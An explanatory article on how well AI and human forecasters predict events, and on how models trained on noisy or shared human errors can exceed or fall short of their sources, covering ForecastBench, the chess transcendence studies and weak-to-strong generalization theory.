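Reducing noise contributed the most each time. The training was meant to correct biases, such as ignoring how often similar events had happened before, but almost all of its benefit came from making forecasts less erratic. Superforecasters were also better informed than other people, but their advantage came more from discipline than from unusual insight into the news. The model may slightly overstate the contribution of noise reduction, since its noise estimate includes overconfidence and can include systematic effects that the model fails to capture.

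Satopää and colleagues estimate that eliminating noise would cut ordinary forecasters' error by roughly half, and that eliminating bias or supplying complete information would each cut it by about a quarter. These shares are averages over the different orders in which the three problems could be fixed, including orders in which the forecaster already has perfect knowledge of the future when the noise is removed. Processing error is instead the error that would disappear if bias and noise were eliminated and information stayed the same. With the estimates for untrained individuals, the model's expected Brier score would then fall from about 0.24 to 0.12 (the observed score was 0.21). So perhaps half of an untrained person's error in forecasting world events is processing error.

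Superforecasters have much less to gain from reducing noise and bias. Their noise was 0.28 on the model's scale, against 1.02 for untrained individuals, and their bias was close to zero. An AI that only avoided noise and bias would easily beat a member of the public but might only match the best forecasters.

### Are the best forecasters already near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted something close to this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that machines beat people easily at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks do. In forecasting,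 they argue, much of the error comes from randomness in the events themselves, so trained people are already near the limit of possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction is hard to make precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for small human failings such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

Some older evidence supports them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film revenues. If people betting money can barely improve on a formula that uses little more than each team's record, there may not be much left to predict.

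But sport is a poor guide to politics, according to the same post. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a game with a known result. In the sports study, the best human forecasts beat always saying 50% by about 0.04 Brier points. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, where many questions are about politics, professional forecasters beat it by 0.13. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 and a perfect forecast scores 0, so the professionals are still about 0.12 short of perfect. Nobody knows how much of that gap is due to randomness. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%.

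### Parity on ForecastBench

The main public test of the prediction is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records, and half are "market" questions from prediction platforms. The institute used this benchmark for its July 2026 finding that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time a named system had done so. Cassi's software breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, filters it for relevance and combines forecasts from several language models.

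A system that is "indistinguishable" from superforecasters may still be less accurate, because a small sample can fail to show a real difference. The institute tested whether superforecasters were more accurate than each system and got *p*-values of 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each *p*-value is the probability of a human lead at least as large as the one observed if the superforecasters and the system were equally good. Large values mean that the data don't show a difference between them.

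Comparing people with AI on this benchmark takes some statistical work, because they answered different questions. For market questions, the scorers subtract the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own, so that nobody gains from drawing easy questions. They then add back the average difficulty of all market questions and convert the result *B* to an index:

index = (1 − √*B*) × 100

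A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 on this index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. In August 2026, Cassi's score on market questions was 76.6, and the superforecasters' was 75.6.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The human forecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although debate and revision are central to how superforecasters normally work. According to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the forecasters faced many questions under severe time limits, and each question had about eight forecasters, while one of the company's basic projects would use at least 16.

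The age of the human forecasts seems to matter less than the conditions in which people made them. People's forecasting ability probably hasn't changed much in two years, except that they can now use better AI for research. But in the earlier tournament, putting trained people in teams cut their Brier score from 0.19 to 0.14, a larger difference than any between Cassi and the superforecasters. ForecastBench therefore shows that AI has roughly matched superforecasters who worked alone and in a hurry. The institute plans a new round with human forecasters in autumn 2026.

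The published index is also misleading about how the gap closed. In April 2026, Good Judgment could cite a human lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, though their forecasts had not changed, because newly resolved questions were harder on average and the scoring formula lowers everyone's index when that happens. The reversal was still real. The best AI in April was slightly less accurate than the market price, and Cassi's system from May was clearly more accurate.

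### Live tournaments

Tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup avoid the problem of old human forecasts, because people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. AI systems took three of the top five places in the Cup in September 2026, but Hindustan Times cautions that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only about the next four months. Entrants also scored more the longer they stayed close to the right answer, which suits a program that can check the news all day.

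Metaculus also runs a contest between AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. When Metaculus (2026) launched the current version in February, it projected that AI would pass the professionals by the middle of 2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the leading AI team scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, where zero would be a tie. The summer 2026 gap is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935).

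Individual professionals still did better than individual AI systems that summer. Four of the ten professionals outscored every AI entrant, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. So AI can win an open contest and still be no better than a team of professionals. A team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.08, far worse than a team of only the top ten AI entrants, because the weaker systems lowered its score.

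None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people. But in about a year, AI forecasters went from clearly worse than people to nearly as good. If their scores rise well above those of professional teams in 2027, the claim that people were already near the limit will be wrong. If the scores level off where they are, that claim will look much stronger.

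The tests also leave out some forecasts that matter to decision-makers, including conditional ones, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there still thought AI was behind superforecasters on conditional questions.

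### Beating the market price

ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price with each market question, so an AI can get a respectable score by repeating a price that other people worked out. Good Judgment cites the benchmark's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how many entrants forecast better than the market price, using 527 sets of forecasts, including the superforecasters', each with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each set, Dominus repeatedly redrew the questions at random to estimate how much the average score might vary by luck. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, 442 entrants were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better.

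Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the market. Their Brier scores were lower than the market's by 0.0220 and 0.0173, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two, since other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable. Although the headline result is that none of the hundreds of entrants was proven to beat the market, there is decent evidence that the two at the centre of the dispute both did.

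The published scores are consistent with these margins. The market price had an average Brier score of 0.0769. Subtracting the superforecasters' margin of 0.0173 leaves 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6, the figure on the leaderboard. Cassi's margin gives 76.6, which also matches. The superforecasters' margin also reproduces their April score of 80.3 when the formula uses the lower average difficulty at that time. These checks confirm how the scoring works, but not the count of 442, which depends on Dominus's own analysis of 423,396 forecasts.

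That count is flawed because the price in the prompt was ten days old when forecasts were due, but the benchmark compares forecasts with the price on the due date. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on the 3,175 questions where both are known. Dominus's test therefore shows that 442 entrants did worse than the newer price, but some of them may have matched or beaten the price they were given. Allowing for the average difference would raise Cassi's margin from 0.022 to about 0.030. The Forecasting Research Institute defends the later price by arguing that entrants in the tournament have tools and could look up something more recent, which is fair for systems that search the web.

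Dominus also calculated that an entrant who submitted the older price unchanged would score 70.9 on the index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below that. This comparison uses the right price but makes no allowance for luck. It still suggests that most AI forecasters in mid-2026 would have done at least as well by copying the market.

### Reading more or reasoning better

An AI can beat a human forecaster by finding more evidence or by using the same evidence better. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the search tools of the tournament entrants, show how much evidence can matter. Each model forecasts the same questions twice, once with the market price and once without. Their typical score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price. The price alone would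 have scored 70.9, which means the models' own reasoning introduced processing error that made the forecasts slightly worse.

The best systems are much stronger than these baselines, but they also depend heavily on what they read. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that AI's main advantage over people is the volume of research it can do. Preseen's system read results in Amharic from the electoral board's files for a question about an Ethiopian election, and monitored Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week, but considers its judgement generally worse than a person's. People often rely on judgement because they don't have time to work out how often similar things have happened before, whereas an AI can look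 up the cases.

A Financial Times test, summarised by Good Judgment, fits this account. An AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, and its written explanations showed that it had relied on market prices. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 decision: they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence that people reason better from the same data, because it covers only one decision and Good Judgment has an interest in the result.

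Privileged sources also don't appear to be decisive. One start-up, Mantic, gives its AI paywalled datasets, but a single developer, Jeffrey Liang, built the system that won the Metaculus Cup. According to Hindustan Times, he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so improvements in the underlying language models seem to account for much of the progress. But newer models are better at both finding sources and reasoning about them, and this evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

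The question is hard partly because the answer depends on what counts as the evidence. If it is only what a forecaster has read, the AI that has read the Amharic files has better evidence and so a lower Bayes risk. If it is everything publicly available, the person who never opened those files had the same evidence and failed to use it. On that view, lack of time is another cause of processing error, and probably the largest one left among skilled forecasters.

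A direct experiment would be to give professional forecasters the documents an AI had collected and see whether they matched or beat the AI. If they beat it, the AI's advantage would lie in its research, and the best forecasts would come from people and AI working together. Many forecasters already work this way. One at Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI as he would another professional.

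### Why life outcomes resist prediction

Forecasting tournaments mostly concern public events, about which there is plenty to read. Predicting what will happen to a particular person has proved harder, even with far more data than any human judge could absorb. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020).

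The data came from a study that had followed several thousand American children, most of them born to unmarried parents, since birth. Researchers received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades, the child's persistence ("grit"), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. The organisers released half of the families' outcomes for building models and kept the rest for testing.

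They scored each entry by how far it reduced the squared error that would result from predicting the average for everyone:

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best scores among 160 teams, many of which used advanced machine learning, were only about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four predictors chosen by a researcher who knew the field did almost as well. For any given outcome, the teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to what actually happened, and every method tended to do badly on the same families.

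This doesn't prove that the outcomes are random. With about 2,000 families to learn from and six times as many variables, even an excellent method could miss complicated patterns. The outcomes were also measured with error. If 30% of the variation in a questionnaire score comes from people answering carelessly or differently from day to day, a model that predicted each child's true level of persistence perfectly would still score only 0.7.

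To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They divided prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* is what remains even with the best possible rule for the available variables, and corresponds to the Bayes risk. *Learning error* arises because a model has to estimate that rule from limited data, and is a form of processing error. In the interviews, they learned of events that happened after the predictors were collected, and circumstances that no survey question had covered. Adding more families to the dataset would reduce learning error, but it wouldn't supply information that nobody had recorded, such as a bereavement or a neighbour's help.

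Records may already contain information in a form that older methods couldn't use. *Large Language Models Predict Cognition and Education Close to or Better Than Genomics or Expert Assessment* (Tobias Wolfram, 2025) uses data from a British study of people born in 1958. At age 11, they wrote essays of about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Language models helped predict the children's cognitive ability from these essays about as well as their teachers' assessments did, and better than genetic data did. The essays, teachers' assessments and genetic data together explained about 38% of the variation in how far the children eventually went in education.

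That is almost twice the best score in the Fragile Families Challenge. However, schooling is probably easier to predict than eviction or job loss, because it builds up over many years and depends strongly on abilities already visible at 11. The essays had been in the archive since 1969, so in this case an AI did extract more from old evidence, but more than 60% of the variation remained unexplained.

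## Learning from human answers with random mistakes

Goldberg's formulas copied individual psychologists' judgments and were usually more accurate than the psychologists themselves. In the first stage of its training, a language model similarly learns to predict what millions of people wrote, without being told which statements were true. If people's mistakes are random, the model can be more accurate than even the most reliable person it learned from.

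### Voting over independent errors

Three people who read the same laboratory report can't vote away its mistakes. Suppose instead that three laboratories each test a fresh sample from the patient. Each report is right 80% of the time, and the laboratories make their mistakes independently. The majority is wrong only when at least two reports are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

With three independent reports, the error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. With five it would be 5.8%, and with eleven about 1.2%. This doesn't break the limit set by the Bayes risk, because three independent reports are better evidence than one.

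For a yes-or-no question, voting helps only if each source is right more often than wrong. If each of three sources were wrong 60% of the time, the majority would be wrong 65% of the time. With many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any particular wrong one. If 100 people name the capital of a little-known country, and 20 know it while the other 80 scatter their guesses over 50 cities, the right answer will still almost certainly get the most votes. These calculations fail if the sources make the same mistakes, for example because three laboratories bought the same faulty test kit.

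### What random label errors cost

An AI can get the benefit of a vote even when each training case has only one label, because it can pool the labels of similar cases. Suppose a certain shadow on a scan always means infection, and the people who label the scans are wrong 20% of the time at random. Of 1,000 scans with the shadow, they will label about 800 "infected" and 200 "healthy". An AI that learns to give the more common label will be right about every such scan.

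The price is that the AI needs more examples. Let *q* be the true share of infected patients among those with some symptom, and let *η* be the share of labels that are flipped at random. The share of these patients with the label "infected" is then

*q*(1 − *η*) + (1 − *q*)*η* = ½ + (1 − 2*η*)(*q* − ½)

Random flips therefore multiply every departure from an even split by 1 − 2*η*. Chance variation in a measured share falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so finding the weaker pattern takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*η*)² times as many examples. When 20% of the labels are wrong, the AI needs about 2.8 times as much data as it would with correct labels. At 40% it needs 25 times as much, and at 45% it needs 100 times as much. At 50% the labels contain no information, so no amount of data is enough.

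In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Dana Angluin and Philip Laird considered a learner that has a finite list of possible rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. They proved that, with enough examples, the learner will very probably pick a rule that is close to correct. The number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2*η*)², where *η* is the probability that a label is wrong.

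The formula also shows how to repair a probability that bad labels have distorted. In the first section, random errors in one label in six made an 80% accurate report look only 70% accurate. An AI that knew the labels' error rate could have worked backwards:

0.5 + (0.70 − 0.5) / (1 − 2/6) = 0.80

The labels alone don't reveal how many of them are wrong, so someone would have to check a sample.

### Copying chess players without their blunders

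Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model that only imitates experts can beat the best of them. They began with a proof that it can't do so by straightforward imitation. Suppose that *k* experts answer every kind of question equally often, and that a model learns their habits perfectly. Its probability of giving answer *y* to question *x* is the average of theirs:

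*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*)

If the model samples each answer from these probabilities, it is in effect copying a randomly chosen expert on each question. Its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

A language model's *temperature* setting controls how it picks among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, it picks each answer with the probability it learned. Lower temperatures favour the more probable answers, and near zero the model always gives the most probable one, which amounts to a vote among the experts it learned from. Suppose each question has ten possible answers, and two experts each know the answers to a different half of the questions and guess at random on the rest. Each expert is right 55% of the time, and so is a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1. But on every question the model learns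 a probability of 55% for the right answer and only 5% for each wrong one, so at a temperature near zero it is right every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models that learned chess from a database of about a billion games played on the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on those up to 1300 and a third on those up to 1500. The models saw each game as a string of text and learned to predict the next character. They were never shown a board or the rules, and they learned only from people's games, not by playing against themselves. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

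At a temperature near zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 would take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model did better than the players it was trained on.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the weakest model's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised this chance only from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly for a while and then make one terrible move. If they do so at different moments, the most common move in any position is rarely a blunder.

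The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games were too alike. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the range of moves players chose narrowed from the 1000 group to the 1300 group, and again to the 1500 group. On this account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player falls short of a 2000 player because of missing knowledge. Most players rated 1500 lack the same knowledge, so a vote among them can't supply it.

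That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Most positions after the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the comparison leaves out much of the middle of the game, where many games are decided. The two successful models also stopped at about the same rating, although their teachers differed by 300 points. Perhaps a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get far beyond 1500 regardless of whose games it learns from. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

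Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### Combining what different people know

The proof that plain imitation can't win assumes that every expert answers every kind of question equally often. Real people mostly write about subjects they know, and this gives an imitator another way to get ahead. Suppose that a lawyer and a doctor answer yes-or-no questions, half of them legal and half medical. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, or 70% overall. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 is right

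0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

or 86% of the time, well ahead of both. If people instead wrote mostly about what they didn't understand, with the doctor giving 90% of the legal answers and the lawyer 90% of the medical ones, the model would be right only 54% of the time. Cunningham gives astrology and conspiracy theories as subjects where the most talkative people may be the least accurate, so that an AI that imitates them could do worse than an average person.

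Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this route *skill selection*. They distinguish it from *skill denoising*, in which random errors cancel out as they did in chess, and from *skill generalization*, in which a model answers a question that none of its sources could answer by combining what several of them know. For skill selection with two experts *a* and *b*, they derive a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both:

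E[(*rₐ* − *r_b*)(*gₐ* − *g_b*)] > 0

Here *r* is how well an expert answers a given question, *g* is the probability that an answer to that question in the training data comes from that expert, and E is the average over questions. The expert who answers better must also tend to answer more often.

To test the three routes, Abreu and colleagues needed facts that were not in any language model's training data, so they took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones. They created simulated experts who each knew part of the network, had them write short paragraphs about it, and trained models on those paragraphs.

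In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was independently wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. As with the little-known capital, choosing the most probable answer worked because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one came up repeatedly.

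In the selection test, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only some areas, covering 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts to cover many areas between them, the models' accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell when the researchers had the experts write more about areas they didn't know.

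Skill generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a certain novel, another knows where that writer was born, and nobody knows both. The model has to say where the novel's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts, which it learned almost perfectly, and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that needed two experts, it got 34% right, against 20% for simple guessing, such as naming the most common place. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, here the author's name, raised it to over 60%.

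The training data contained all the information needed for those answers, and the experts in this test wrote nothing false, so the remaining errors were processing error. Writing out the intermediate step helps because it splits a question that no expert could answer into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. The model was small, so the figures are weak evidence of what the largest models can do.

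The three routes correspond to the first three of five mechanisms that Cunningham had described in 2023.

| Cunningham's mechanism | How an imitating AI gains | Name in Abreu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It gives the average or most common answer every time | Skill denoising |
| Specialization | It answers each question like the people who write about that subject | Skill selection |
| Interpolation | It combines what different people know | Skill generalization |
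| Priors | It starts with different assumptions and finds a pattern that people missed | None |
| Tacit knowledge | It learns to produce what people can only recognise as good | None |

Cunningham illustrates the fourth mechanism with a model trained on old astronomical records. The model might learn a cycle in the movements of Venus that no astronomer of the time had noticed. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, it would answer as those astronomers would have, based on their mistaken theory. But it could give the right position if asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". An AI that learns from people's writing can therefore contain better predictions than it gives when asked directly.

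The fifth mechanism depends on people being better at judging answers than at producing them. In a study that Cunningham cites, a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the raters had explicit criteria and the human writers weren't clearly rewarded for meeting them.

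Cunningham thinks that reducing noise and combining specialists can make an AI better than the best single person, but that only the last three mechanisms could make it better than the best person on each separate question. When he wrote, he had found no clear example of a language model reliably answering a question that no human could.

### When a weak model teaches a strong one

An AI can also learn from the labels of a less capable AI. Researchers study this partly because people may face a similar problem when they have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a weak model, the teacher, on a task, then trained a stronger model, the student, using only the teacher's answers as labels. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour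 and Najafi, 2026), a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models.

The result is surprising because training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) offers one explanation. Suppose the task is to recognise dogs, and the teacher can recognise a dog's face but not its tail. The teacher correctly labels pictures that show both, and from these a more capable student can also learn what a tail looks like. The student can then recognise a dog from the tail alone, where the teacher could only guess.

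Oh and colleagues simulated this with artificial data in which 30% of cases had only the hard feature. The teacher guessed on these and was right about the rest, so its accuracy was 85%. A student trained on 20,000 of the teacher's labels became almost perfectly accurate early in training.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tied the size of the improvement to how far the student departs from its labels. For numerical answers and squared error, they proved that

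student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. For example, suppose that a teacher values four identical flats at $80,000, $130,000, $90,000 and $140,000, when each is really worth $100,000. In units of $10,000, its average squared error is

(2² + 3² + 1² + 4²) / 4 = 7.5

The student knows that the flats are identical, so it can only give them all the same value. The value closest to the teacher's four answers is their average, $110,000. The misfit is

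(3² + 2² + 2² + 3²) / 4 = 6.5

and the student's error is 1² = 1, which is exactly 7.5 − 6.5. The student has removed the scatter in the teacher's valuations. The remaining error is the teacher's tendency to value flats $10,000 too high on average, which no amount of fitting to these labels would reveal.

A student that answered at random would disagree with the teacher a lot, so disagreement isn't valuable in itself. The theorem requires that the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can and that it can represent the truth, as the student in the example could by valuing every flat at $100,000. The set of rules the student can choose from must also be *convex*, meaning that an average of any two rules in the set is also in the set. When the student can't represent the truth, or sees only a limited number of labels, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how far the conditions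 fail.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification losses. Modern neural networks don't generally satisfy the convexity condition. The paper also proves the result without that condition for students built by averaging several models, but with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

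*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both the convexity condition and the requirement that the student can represent the truth. Its inequality again has an extra error term, which vanishes if the student's answers match the average answers of all the teachers that could have led to that student. The student therefore gains most reliably when it learns what many similar teachers would agree on rather than the quirks of its own teacher. In the paper's experiments with language models, students trained on the combined labels of several weak teachers consistently had lower loss than students with a single teacher, so much of the effect is the same as in voting.

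### How large the gain can be, and when it disappears

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied the largest possible improvement in a simplified kind of neural network, where only the last layer learns. They measured error on a scale where a model that always answers zero scores 1. On this scale, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's:

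student's error ≥ (teacher's error)²

A teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2025. Oliveira and Paquette showed that a student can come within a constant factor of that bound when the pattern to be learned is simple, but their proof relies on an approximation that they checked only by simulation. Nobody has shown that the same limit holds for large language models.

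The student in this analysis has to stop training at the right time, because it learns the broad pattern in the teacher's answers first and the teacher's mistakes later. If it trains for too long, it ends up with exactly the teacher's error. When the truth combines several patterns, the best time to stop may be different for each. In one example, the student's error could fall only to about the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3. With a teacher's error of 0.001, that is about 0.00001, ten times the square of the teacher's error. If part of the truth is too complicated for the teacher to represent, the student's error can be lower than the teacher's only by a constant factor, however small the teacher's error becomes.

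Training a student on too many labels can harm it in the same way as training it for too long. Oh and colleagues trained a student to classify pairs of handwritten digits as odd or even, after making some digits very faint and surrounding them with visual noise. The labels came from a weaker network trained on 500 correctly labelled examples. The table shows the percentage of new examples each network classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

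| Teacher's labels used | Teacher | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 | +0.7 |

The student did worse than its teacher with 500 labels and lost most of its advantage with more than 1,500. The students' results varied by up to 4 percentage points between runs, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence.

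Zeinalpour and Najafi reached a similar conclusion mathematically. Their teacher and student were equally capable, used the same training method and trained until they fitted their data completely. In many settings, the student did better than the teacher only when the teacher provided neither too few nor too many labels. When the student had more capacity than the teacher, extra labels could be harmless if the student's size limited how much of the teacher's error it could absorb. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher labels eventually removed the gain even when the student was much more capable.

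This seems to contradict Angluin and Laird's finding that more data can make up for bad labels, but the two cases involve different kinds of mistakes. When labels are flipped at random, one mistake doesn't help predict the next, so the errors have no pattern for an AI to learn. A weak model, however, repeats the same mistake on the same kind of case. With only a few labels, these mistakes look like noise and a student tends to smooth them out, but with many labels they form a regular pattern, which a capable student learns along with everything else.

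*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly recommends using an accurate teacher with well-calibrated probabilities and not training the student for too long. Without some correct answers, it is hard to tell when to stop training. In the simulation by Oh and colleagues with 20,000 labels, the student's agreement with its teacher kept rising while its accuracy on new cases fell, so anyone checking only against the teacher's labels would have thought the student was still improving.

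## Mistakes that people share, in training answers and in answer keys

Voting removes mistakes that differ from one source to the next. If the same thing misleads every source, they all give the same wrong answer, and an AI that learns from them has no evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Why more reports stop helping

In an earlier example, a tenth of patients took a drug that reverses the laboratory's result, and the report was wrong for one in nine of the others, which made it right 80% of the time overall. Suppose now that the patients' files don't mention the drug and that three laboratories test each patient. For patients on the drug, all three reports are wrong. For the others, the laboratories make mistakes independently. The majority is then wrong about 13% of the time:

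0.1 + 0.9 × [3 × (1/9)² × (8/9) + (1/9)³] = 0.131

The table compares this with the earlier case, where each report was also right 80% of the time but all the mistakes were independent.

| Number of reports | Majority wrong, independent mistakes | Majority wrong, drug misleads every laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.05% |

However many laboratories take part, the vote is wrong for every patient on the drug, so its error rate never falls below 10%.

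Training on more cases doesn't correct a mistake that most labelers share. Suppose radiologists mistake a certain harmless scar for an infection in 900 of every 1,000 scans that show it, and label those scans "infected". An AI that sees a million of these scans is trained on about 900,000 wrong labels and becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

Unanimous agreement can even be a bad sign. When eleven laboratories test a patient who isn't on the drug, at least one usually makes a mistake, but when the patient is on the drug, they always agree. If all eleven reports agree, they are wrong 29% of the time. If all fifty out of fifty agree, they are wrong about 98% of the time, so an AI that knew about the drug should conclude the opposite.

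But nobody can detect the drug from the reports alone. A second hospital could have no patients on the drug, but a tenth whose cases are so clear that every laboratory gets them right. Every pattern of reports would be exactly as common there as at the first hospital. Fifty matching reports would almost certainly be wrong at the first hospital and almost certainly right at the second, and no analysis of the reports could show which hospital they came from.

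### What disagreement leaves out

The same problem arises whenever an AI compares its sources only with one another. Write each source's answer as the truth plus a shared error plus an error of its own. The difference between two sources' answers is then

(truth + shared error + own error of A) − (truth + shared error + own error of B) = own error of A − own error of B

When an AI compares its sources with each other, the truth and the error they share both cancel out. It can therefore learn a lot about how the sources differ, but it cannot learn how far they are all off in the same direction, however many comparisons it makes.

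Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this gap can reverse the decision about which of several weaker teachers a student model should trust. In their example, each case has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Teacher 1 always answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and teacher 2 always answers −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The student can't use *v*, so after training on teacher 1 it answers 2*u* + *z*, and after training on teacher 2 it answers −2*u* + *z*.

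The correct answer is ½*u* + *v* in one possible world and −½*u* − *v* in another. An answer's average squared error is the sum of the squares of the coefficients that remain after subtracting the correct answer. In the first world, for example, teacher 1 is off by 1.5*u* + *z*, so the average squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25.

| Average squared error | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
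|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

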